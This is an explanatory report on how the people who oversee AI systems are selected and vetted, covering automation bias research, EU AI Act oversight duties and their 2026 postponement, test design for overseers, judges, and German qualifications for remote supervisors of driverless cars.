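# How the people who oversee AI systems are selected and vetted

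## Who oversees AI systems and why their selection matters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to check an AI system or its outputs and giving them the power to correct, stop or report it. These people are called overseers. The European Union's AI Act requires them for the systems it classes as high-risk, and some companies appoint them voluntarily. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight is deliberate, so somebody has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in an organisation. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, and they list who qualifies for the job among the basic questions that still need an answer.

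Overseeing AI systems takes very different forms. In a hiring case that Gaube and colleagues work through, an AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 percent fit, and a hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. She may ignore a score, and should do so when bad audio or an unfamiliar accent has caused errors in the transcript it is based on. A rater scores chatbot answers, and the developer uses scores like these to train the next version of the model. An outside auditor tests a system after it has been running for a while, for example to check whether it has treated men and women alike. A trustee of an AI company may never look at an output, but can choose or dismiss the directors who decide what the company builds.

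It would be odd to recruit these four people in the same way, or to ignore who recruits them. It seems natural for the hiring manager's employer to pick her, but less comfortable for a company under audit to pick its own auditor.

### Two roles and two ways to fail

Johann Laux of the University of Oxford sorts overseers by whether they can affect the system's initial decision. First-degree overseers, such as a hiring manager, can, and Laux calls this counterfactual influence. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeals bodies, can only correct a decision after it has been made. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has both. Its content moderators decide whether a post that the software has flagged stays up, and its Oversight Board hears appeals against such decisions. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had taken down.

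The rater and the trustee fit the scheme less well. A rater's scores shape future outputs, so her role is close to a developer's. Laux accepts that developers have counterfactual influence, but he would give them oversight duties only case by case. For example, whoever sets the fraud score at which a bank rejects a card payment determines the outcome of thousands of cases without reviewing any of them. The trustee does not change or reverse individual outputs. Her role is closest to that of a second-degree overseer, but one step further removed.

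A person in either role can fail because she lacks the skill or because she has a reason not to use it. Laux combines the two roles with the two causes of failure to get four areas of concern, each shown here with an example.

| | First-degree overseer | Second-degree overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | A doctor knows medicine but cannot tell when the AI's treatment advice is wrong | An auditor lacks the statistics to find bias in that advice |
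| Bad incentives | A moderator has too little time for each case and accepts whatever the software proposes | An auditor goes easy on a client whose repeat business she wants |

The matrix is useful mainly because a remedy for the problem in one cell can fail to fix the problem in another, or make it worse. An exam may identify auditors who cannot do statistics, but it does nothing about an auditor's wish to win the next contract. Replacing auditors every few years, one of the six design principles Laux proposes, helps against cosy relationships, but he concedes that it reduces competence because each new auditor has to learn the work. The competence required also differs by role, so the auditor of a hospital's AI system may not need the full medical education required of the doctor who uses it.

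Choosing good overseers may also not be enough when several people share the job. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who was responsible for what in their hiring case, they found that two formally designated overseers could each leave the problem to the other.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

A hospital that needs someone to check an AI system for reading head scans can illustrate the rest of the vocabulary.

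*Selection* means choosing who becomes an overseer, by appointment, test, election, lottery or track record. *Vetting* means looking for disqualifying facts about a candidate or a serving overseer. The hospital selects an overseer when it picks one of five radiologists, and vets her when it checks whether she owns shares in the software company.

*Competence* means the measured ability to tell good AI outputs from bad ones in a given task, so an eminent radiologist who misses the software's typical errors lacks it. *Integrity* is the disposition to report and act honestly even when doing so is against the person's own interests. A radiologist who spots the errors but keeps quiet because the hospital's director championed the purchase has competence without integrity. *Independence* is freedom from financial, employment or other ties that would bias an overseer's judgement. Unlike integrity,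 it depends on the overseer's situation rather than her character, so a radiologist on the vendor's payroll lacks independence even if she reports every fault she finds.

An *open criterion* is a requirement published before the selection. A *verifiable criterion* is a requirement that outsiders can use evidence to confirm was met. "Sound judgement", printed in a job advertisement, is open but not verifiable. A hospital's requirement that candidates find at least 90 of 100 planted errors is verifiable if the hospital releases the test results, but it is open only if the hospital announced it beforehand.

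*Trust* is what people feel or show towards an overseer, and *trustworthiness* is whether she deserves it. Patients who take comfort from a doctor's signature on an AI report trust her, but she is not trustworthy if she signed it without reading it. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by psychologists and legal scholars for general readers, reports limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI but strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to see AI used. This effect does not depend on the human achieving anything, so public confidence in an overseer is poor evidence that somebody chose her well.

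Finally, *legitimacy* is the right to hold a power over others, as distinct from the skill to use it well. A skilled radiologist who overrules her colleagues' diagnoses without the authority to do so lacks legitimacy, even if she is entirely trustworthy.

### Leaning on the machine, or ignoring it

Automation bias gets in the way of competent oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe two forms of it in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military decisions. Users make errors of omission when they do nothing because the system raises no alarm, and errors of commission when they act on wrong advice from the system.

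Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

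Researchers can measure automation bias fairly directly. They ask for a person's own answer, then show the person wrong advice from the system and count how often a correct answer becomes incorrect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes how this method isolates automation bias from other errors of reasoning. An employer could in principle test candidates the same way.

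Asking candidates how sceptical they are would be a weak substitute. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of particular races. Without AI, people chose across the groups at equal rates, but with biased recommendations they picked the favoured applicants up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), a later framework for measuring bias in language models. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant could, under some conditions, still follow their bias. Taking an implicit association test (a sorting exercise designed to reveal unconscious associations) before the screening could raise the likelihood of choosing applicants who ran against racial stereotypes by 13%.

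There is a little evidence that some groups of people resist these habits better than others. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and a chance to change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, the cadets' trust in the algorithm was closer to what was warranted. The researchers suspect that military training, including training with AI, is the reason, but say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, so anyone choosing overseers cannot tell from this comparison whether the academy made the cadets careful or admitted people who already were. The cadets were also volunteers filling in a survey, fewer than half of the 529 invited, so the results may not apply to officers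 using a real targeting system.

People make more automation-bias errors when they work with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to earlier work by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. A candidate who did well in a trial with mediocre software may therefore do worse once the software improves. Hiring experts does not solve the problem either. Laux reads the older experiments as a sign that untrained overseers may defer too readily, while experts may lose accuracy by overrating their own judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the problem also appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. A score from one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

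### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Policymakers had assumed, without examining the evidence, that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. Green argues from experimental research that they mostly cannot. He also argues that ineffective oversight mainly makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm.

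Oversight is hard because organisations tend to bring in an AI system that does the task better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. In-Mind gives the example of a hypothetical hospital tool, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases where doctors are right in 80%. Over 100 patients, a doctor who always substitutes her own diagnosis lowers the number of correct diagnoses to 80, while one who never intervenes leaves it at 90 and contributes nothing. To beat 90, she must correct more wrong diagnoses than she overturns right ones, and there are nine right ones for every wrong one. If she corrects half of DocBot's ten errors, she gains five correct diagnoses, but she loses that whole gain if she also overturns five of the 90 that were already correct, or one in 18.

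So it matters most whether the doctor disagrees with DocBot in the cases it gets wrong, and her own diagnostic record, which a hospital would naturally look at when choosing her, doesn't quite measure that. According to In-Mind's reading of the research, people have trouble with this, and humans and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

Human oversight does sometimes work, though. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters working from AI-recommended shortlists and scored how fairly the results treated men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters worked through them, the score was 0.791, compared with 0.813 when recruiters searched by hand without recommendations. Oversight closed most of the gap between the AI's recommendations and the manual search, which is evidence against a blanket claim that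 people cannot oversee AI effectively. However, Green's claim is about most policies rather than all tasks, and these recruiters knew how to do the job without AI. The scores also don't measure whether the shortlists contained better candidates.

Green's argument implies that choosing overseers more carefully helps only where somebody can do the task. If nobody can find the errors in the time available, people who pass an entrance exam will still fail at the job. Working conditions are often the obstacle. Green has said that overseers are frequently "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), an article written for his university. A doctor with no authority to change DocBot's output cannot correct its errors either, however carefully the hospital picked her. But selection may determine whether oversight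 works when some people can do the task and others cannot.

Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show, by experiment if necessary, that people can perform the proposed oversight. Laux sees much merit in this where there is a workable benchmark, such as deaths and injuries avoided. He is more doubtful about overseers who are supposed to protect fundamental rights, because someone must first decide what a fair outcome is. That seems right, and it is a problem for selection as well, because candidates' decisions cannot be scored without a standard for which ones are correct.

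### Five questions for any procedure

Institutions choose overseers in ways that range from a manager's nod to a public lottery. Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who sets the criteria? A company that writes the requirements for its own auditor can write them around the auditor it wants.
2. Are the criteria published? Candidates and critics cannot object to a requirement that they have never seen.
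3. What evidence must a candidate show? In the hiring case of Gaube and colleagues, each overseer has had training for her role, but the description mentions no test that she had to pass.
4. Who checks that evidence? A test result means less if the only people who have seen it are those who wanted the candidate appointed.
5. Who can remove the overseer, and for what? Gaube and colleagues warn that working with AI can wear away the very expertise that overseeing it requires, so even a good appointment may need undoing after some years. But a manager who can dismiss an overseer for lost skill may also be able to dismiss her for an unwelcome report.

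## Staff assigned as overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets organisations that use AI systems choose their own overseers. It calls these organisations deployers, a term that covers companies, public authorities and anyone else who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. The company that develops the system and puts it on the market is the provider. For example, a hospital that buys software for reading head scans is a deployer, and the software company is the provider.

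Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems have duties concerning overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the high-risk uses.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Article 14 is mostly about how the provider builds the system. Under its fourth paragraph, the provider has to deliver the system in a form that allows the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

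- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements apply to the product. A provider can satisfy (c) with a clear display and good instructions, even if the hospital then assigns an overseer who never reads the instructions.

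Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's original proposal mentioned this only in a non-binding recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles). It became a binding duty during the negotiations.

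Article 26(2) of the Act requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence, but the Act names no degree, licence, exam or certificate for them, whereas some laws on driverless cars prescribe qualifications for remote supervisors. A hospital, for example, decides what competence the job requires, picks a radiologist, and decides whether she has it. Article 26(2) doesn't oblige the hospital to publish its criteria or show anyone its evidence before she starts. The hospital can also take her off the job.

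Independent bodies examine some high-risk systems before they reach the market, but they don't examine the people who will oversee them. The Act defines this examination, the conformity assessment, as a check on the requirements in one section of its third chapter. That section includes Article 14 but not Article 26. So even if an outside body has tested the hospital's software thoroughly, nobody outside the hospital has assessed the radiologist as an overseer. A regulator or a court may do so later, most likely after something has gone wrong.

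### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act is stricter about systems that recognise people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important because it affects how many mistakes the second reviewer catches. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees her colleague's verdict and tends to go along with it, the figure stays close to one in ten. Requiring two signatures also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects one correct match in ten, about 19 in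 a hundred will fail to get both signatures.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of face recognition, so this exemption could cover many of the cases the rule was meant for.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, without changing their wording. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such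 as a medical device. Types of system already lawfully on the market by the relevant date get a grace period for as long as their design stays the same.

The postponement does not apply to Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The Omnibus did weaken the article, however. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both versions. Previously, organisations had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

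A&O Shearman calls the new duty an "obligation of means", meaning that the employer has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a result. Inspectors could previously ask whether a bank's staff knew enough, but now they can ask what the bank did to help them learn. A course might satisfy the duty even if half the staff learned nothing from it. The European Union said it made the change because of the burden on smaller companies and feedback that a strict duty did not suit every organisation. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

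The softer wording of Article 4 does not change Article 26(2), which will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. Of the two, however, only Article 4 applies until December 2027. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must already support its staff's AI literacy, but the AI Act does not yet require the person who checks the scores to be competent to do so.

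The duty to choose a competent overseer may never apply to some AI systems in machinery. The Omnibus moves machinery to a list of products to which only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 is among them. By August 2028, the Commission must add the Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to the separate rules on machinery, but it does not have to add Article 26. A factory could then own an AI-controlled press designed for human oversight without having any duty under the AI Act to put a competent person in charge of it. Workplace safety law may still require one, and so may the AI Act if the system is high-risk on some other ground.

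### The standards are late

Technical standards could in principle define "necessary competence". Harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to have complied with the law. That presumption is not final. Sterz and colleagues point out that a court will still have to decide in a dispute whether the oversight was effective.

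The standards for high-risk AI have taken longer than planned, which is one of the reasons the Omnibus gives for its postponements. In October 2025 the two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, adopted a measure to speed up the work, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with public comment open until 7 October. Most of the headings in the table of contents that DIN released concern the system and the process around it, such as reaction times, ways to override an output, and documentation. Others cover training material, reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and testing for automation bias. The only heading on competency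 is for the people who review matches in remote biometric identification. This fits the document's purpose. DIN describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so employers choosing overseers are not its main audience.

Competence can be standardised. The same European organisations have drafted 26 pages of requirements for another profession in CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), with publication planned for July 2027. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help organisations comply with the section of the Act that contains Article 26, so a standard for choosing overseers may follow.

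### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, describe what the choice of overseer should aim for. They argue that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so an overseer is effective if she can reduce it and wants to. They break this down into four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or her workplace routinely ignores her objections. *Epistemic access* means that she knows enough about the situation to tell that there is a risk and what would avert it, though she doesn't need to know everything about the system. *Self-control* means that she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack it, and so may a rested person whose job is so dull that her mind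 inevitably wanders. *Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Someone could fully meet the other three conditions and still lack fitting intentions, like the racist in an example from Sterz and colleagues, who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On this account, competence is a means to the four conditions rather than a fifth one, because a competent overseer is more likely to know what is going on, stay in control of herself and use her power well.

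The first three conditions are also, roughly, what philosophers require before they hold someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an employer has reason to check them even if it cares little about effectiveness. If the radiologist has no time to look at the scans, she is not to blame for the errors she misses, whatever her job description says. Gaube and colleagues think oversight fails most seriously when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

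Article 14(4) covers most of these conditions, though unevenly. Sterz and colleagues match its provisions on overriding and stopping the system to causal power and self-control, and its provisions on understanding the system to epistemic access. They find the list loosely assembled, with a concrete stop button alongside a vague duty to enable understanding. It mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both. It names automation bias but not the many other psychological effects that could mislead her. They find little in the law that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, since the law regulates what people do rather than what they want.

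An employer can check some of the conditions before it appoints anyone. The paper's definitions suggest the following division, although the paper does not sort the conditions this way.

| Condition | What a selector can check beforehand | What emerges only on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether the controls work and the post carries written authority to use them | Whether managers let her decisions stand |
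| Epistemic access | How well she spots planted errors in realistic cases | Whether she keeps up as the system or the cases change |
| Self-control | Whether she stays attentive through a trial as long as a real shift | How she copes after months of routine |
| Fitting intentions | Whether she has conflicts of interest or a second role that pulls the other way | What she does when an override is costly to her |

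Causal power is the easiest to check and depends little on the candidate. Before interviewing anybody, the hospital can establish that the override works and that whoever does the job may use it. A test helps most with epistemic access. Intentions are the hardest to check because candidates know what they are supposed to say, but the selector can at least look for facts that would give a decent person a reason to do the job badly. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who is supposed to invite only the best candidates and also to watch for unfairness. If she can remedy unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two jobs conflict, and the employer could have seen that from the organisation chart.

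Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder effective oversight, and mark which conditions each one usually affects. Subject-matter expertise, probably the first thing an employer would look for, helps only with causal power and epistemic access. Training is the only factor they mark for all four conditions. They cite an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey to support having people practise on a system that makes mistakes, so that they become better at spotting such mistakes afterwards. This suggests that an employer might sometimes do better to train an ordinary candidate well than to wait for an eminent one. The suggestion is tentative because the paper is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of the mapping need considerable empirical research and that the benefits of training seem inconsistent.

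### Checklists and experiments

How would a regulator find out whether a deployer has chosen well? Langer and colleagues expect the methods to fall somewhere between two extremes.

A checklist is at one end of the range of options. An auditor ticks off whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is cheap and resembles how auditors already test other products, but an overseer could meet every item and still never catch an error. A more detailed list, with required skills or a maximum shift length, would better test whether oversight is effective, but it's unclear how much it should include.

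Overseers can also be tested in an experiment. They work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and choose the right decisions to override. This measures what the Act is supposed to achieve, but it requires people who know how to run and interpret such studies, and the result may not apply to another hospital or another version of the software. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, since a new overseer or a software update could each be a reason to do so.

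Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. This is sensible, but a bad overseer may clearly pass the checklist. It would be better to require an experiment when the stakes are high. A hospital that uses AI to find brain haemorrhages should probably have to run one, or rely on one that the provider ran with similar staff, even if its overseers pass the checklist.

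They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a deployer can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible. Publishing the criterion in advance would make that harder. For example, a hospital that has announced a pass mark for overseers cannot claim after an accident that a lower score was sufficient.

### A test must measure two error rates

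As in the DocBot example, the share of the system's errors that a candidate catches is only half of what the pass mark should cover.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One overseer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly overrides 10% of the correct recommendations. She leaves 20 errors and adds 95, for a total of 115. A second overseer catches 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct recommendations. She leaves 30 errors and adds nine or ten, for a total of about 40.

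| | No overseer | Catches 60%, wrongly overrides 10% | Catches 40%, wrongly overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Errors added | 0 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Total | 50 | 115 | 39.5 |

The first overseer would score best on a test that counted only the errors caught, despite more than doubling the number of mistakes. Counting only wrong overrides would be no better, because someone who approves everything would get a perfect score.

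In general, an overseer reduces the total only if

catch rate ÷ wrong-override rate > correct recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations.

Here the right-hand side is 950 ÷ 50, or 19. The first overseer's ratio of 6 is below this threshold, and the second's ratio of 40 is above it. The threshold rises as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the threshold would be 99, and the second overseer would leave about 16 errors, compared with 10 from the system alone. The hospital would therefore need to test her again after the update, even if she had become no worse at her job.

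All this treats every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. If the system flags possible haemorrhages, missing one may be far worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan. Suppose an error the overseer misses does ten times as much harm as one she adds. The first overseer then scores 295 points of harm, the second about 310 and the system alone 500, so the first is slightly better than the second and both are much better than the system alone. The ranking flips when a missed error is about nine times as harmful as an added one. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before anyone can judge who passed, and the Act leaves this decision to the deployer as well.

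A short test can also misjudge overseers. The second overseer in the original example is useful only if her wrong-override rate stays below about 2%; at 3%, she would leave more errors than the system alone. But in a test with 100 correct recommendations, someone with a true rate of 3% would make no wrong overrides about one time in twenty, and someone with a true rate of 1% would make at least one wrong override more than half the time. With 300 correct recommendations, a cut-off of five wrong overrides would sort the two correctly about nine times in ten.

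If the test also kept a realistic error rate, those 300 correct cases would come with only about 16 wrong ones, too few to measure the catch rate well. Adding more wrong cases would fix this but make the test less like the job. People are more prone to automation bias when a system is reliable, and a candidate who sees an error every other minute has no reason to relax. It may therefore be best to screen out clearly unsuitable candidates with a short test, then plant errors in the ordinary work of those who pass, with a safeguard that stops the errors from reaching a patient.

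### When the error is discrimination

The arithmetic works only if someone can tell which recommendations are wrong, and with discrimination this can be impossible in any single case. Suppose a hiring tool recommends interviews for 30% of the men who apply and 24% of equally qualified women. Of 100 women who apply, about six should have been recommended but were not, and nothing in the files shows which six. A manager who reads all 76 rejections may find every one plausible.

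Selecting that manager carefully won't help much if she sees only one file at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors many outputs together and has the system changed if necessary. Unfair treatment of a group often shows up only when many outputs are examined together. The deployer therefore needs a second person for systemic oversight, and she needs statistical knowledge more than interviewing skills.

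In the experiments described earlier, people who screened résumés with racially biased AI largely followed its recommendations, while recruiters who worked from AI shortlists made the outcome fairer to women and men than the AI's own selection. An employer cannot learn from either study which of its own staff would handle biased recommendations well. It could test candidates by giving them pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, attaching biased recommendations to some, and comparing how they treat each pair. This would also identify people like the racist admissions officer, whose prejudice interview questions are unlikely to reveal.

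After appointing an overseer, the employer could check whether the overseer's overrides favour one group. This often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that EU law normally restricts. A new Article 4a, added by the Omnibus, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The article concerns bias in connection with AI systems, but its recital says that bias can also result from what deployers do, so the article arguably covers the overseer's own decisions, though it does not require deployers to check them for bias.

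Any such test needs a definition of fairness. Langer and colleagues point out that there are several and that no one can satisfy them all at once. An employer that wants equal interview rates for men and women will pass different candidates than one that wants equal treatment of people with identical qualifications. Choosing a definition is a value judgement, and the employer should publish its choice with the pass mark.

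### Judges

Nearly everything above is hard to apply to judges. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain AI systems in the administration of justice. If a court gives its judges a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, the court or the ministry responsible for it is the deployer, and the judge who sees the score and makes the decision is the overseer.

When a court uses an AI tool to score defendants, the judge hearing the case oversees the tool. The state appointed her as a judge, perhaps twenty years before the tool existed, and she hears the case because it was allocated to her, not because the court chose her to oversee the tool. If fixed rules determine which judge hears which case, the court can't pass defendants on to a colleague who is better at spotting bad scores. The Act requires the court to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence,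 but under such rules the judge allocated to the case is the only candidate.

The judge does very well on causal power, since the law lets her disregard the risk score. But her knowledge of the law doesn't make her good at judging statistical predictions. Sterz and colleagues use this situation to explain anchoring. In their example, a judge who sees a high risk score becomes selectively aware of information that fits it and more likely to conclude that the risk is high. They cite research that found such effects in legal experts' sentencing decisions.

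There is good reason to test judges, but it is unclear who may do it. If the ministry of justice counts how often each judge overrides the tool, a judge may start to wonder how many overrides the ministry wants. A government could also use the statistics to remove judges it finds inconvenient. Planting fake errors in real cases might be acceptable for loan applications, but it is not acceptable when someone's liberty is at stake. It is also unclear who should mark the test, because in most disputes the correct decision is whatever a court finally says it is. Risk scores can be checked only against released defendants, since no one can see whether the detained ones would have reoffended.

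A tolerable compromise might be for a body run by judges to do the testing, using closed or invented cases, and to give the results only to the judge concerned. The court could publish averages to show whether judges as a group handle the tool well enough for it to remain in use. The test would then help train judges and vet the tool, but nobody could use it to select or remove a judge. An incompetent overseer could stay in place, but that seems less harmful than letting a ministry grade judges on how they respond to its software.

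The court can also reduce the problem without testing anyone, by withholding the score until the judge has written down her own assessment. Sterz and colleagues discuss this as a possible protection against anchoring. They report that a related measure, making people think about a case for a while before they decide, seems to reduce the effect but also makes people like the system less. That might be tolerable with judges, unless they respond by ignoring the score, which would make the tool useless to the court.

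## Remote supervisors of driverless cars

The EU AI Act lets each deployer decide what competence its overseers need, but German law specifies which degrees remote supervisors of driverless cars may hold, which driving licence they need and how many penalty points disqualify them. In the United States, companies mostly set such requirements themselves. In 2026, members of Congress objected to the choices of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in six American cities.

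### When a car asks for help

A driverless car sometimes meets a situation that its software cannot interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, and six other companies described what happens next in letters to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator. In Waymo's letter, the steps are roughly these:

1. The car sends a request for help, sometimes even though the software could carry on alone.
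2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits. In the vast majority of cases the software settles the question before anyone answers.
4. Otherwise, the assistant looks at the scene and replies. She might check whether the car is empty or clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle.
5. The software compares her suggestion with current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
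6. The assistant goes back to a pool and waits for the next request, probably from another car.

Waymo says the whole exchange takes seconds on average. Its assistants do not watch particular cars for signs of trouble, so the software determines when a human is consulted. If the software misreads a junction with high confidence, it does not alert an assistant.

The assistant is a first-degree overseer in Laux's sense, because her answer can change what the car does. The AI Act calls for a human who can override the system, but her authority is unusual because the system can also override her.

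All this is remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice while the software steers and brakes. In remote driving, the person operates the controls. Aurora says its design makes remote driving impossible. As a last resort, Tesla lets staff take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that would let specially trained staff move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but the company said in February 2026 that nobody had ever used it outside training.

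Remote driving and remote assistance require different skills. A remote driver has to handle a vehicle through a video link, where a short delay can cause a crash. A remote assistant has to understand a scene quickly and know which traffic rules apply, but may never need to steer.

### Germany's list of qualifications

The German Road Traffic Act calls the remote supervisor the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. It defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the car during operation and approve driving manoeuvres. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), in which Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, proposes changes to the law, quotes this definition. The supervisor can also put the car into a "minimal risk condition", which a committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, described as a standstill in the safest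 possible place.

The keeper of the car, usually a company, appoints the supervisor. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, noted that the German act puts responsibility mainly on keepers rather than drivers, and that a private person could hardly fulfil the duties.

An ordinance sets out whom the keeper may appoint. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV, a supervisor must have:

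- a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering;
- completed training on the car in question with its manufacturer;
- a valid driving licence for that class of vehicle;
- proof of personal reliability, consisting of an official certificate of conduct and extracts from two registers of drivers. More than three penalty points disqualify her.

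Parliament last amended the ordinance in May 2026, and all four requirements are still in it.

The supervisor may use deputies if the keeper agrees. Deputies need three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade, but no degree. They need a driving licence only if they drive the car manually or approve manoeuvres. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training must end with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions.

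The ordinance requires no such test for the supervisor. She must complete her training successfully, but the ordinance doesn't say how to check that she has, or require her to repeat it. A new graduate in aircraft engineering could therefore qualify as a supervisor without any work experience, while her deputy must be tested every year, even after 20 years in the job. The same graduate could not take responsibility for maintaining the car, because an engineering degree qualifies someone for that job only if they have also worked in the vehicle sector for three years.

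Some of the supervisor's duties explain why the ministry wanted an engineer. When a car puts itself into the minimal risk condition, she must find out what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before she lets the car continue. If the cause was a defect, she must drive the car manually until someone has fixed it. An engineer is probably better than an experienced taxi driver at deciding whether a faulty sensor makes the car unsafe, though the taxi driver might be better at reading a crowded junction.

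### Who checks the supervisor

German law lets a public authority check a supervisor's appointment before the cars start running. The keeper needs the authority's approval for the area where the cars will operate, and must submit the supervisor's certificate of conduct and register extracts with the application. Under the ordinance, the authority may approve the area only if the staff meet the requirements. It can check again at any time, and the keeper must report any change of staff immediately. The authority cannot dismiss a supervisor, but if the keeper no longer has a suitable supervisor, it must withdraw the approval, which stops the cars from operating there.

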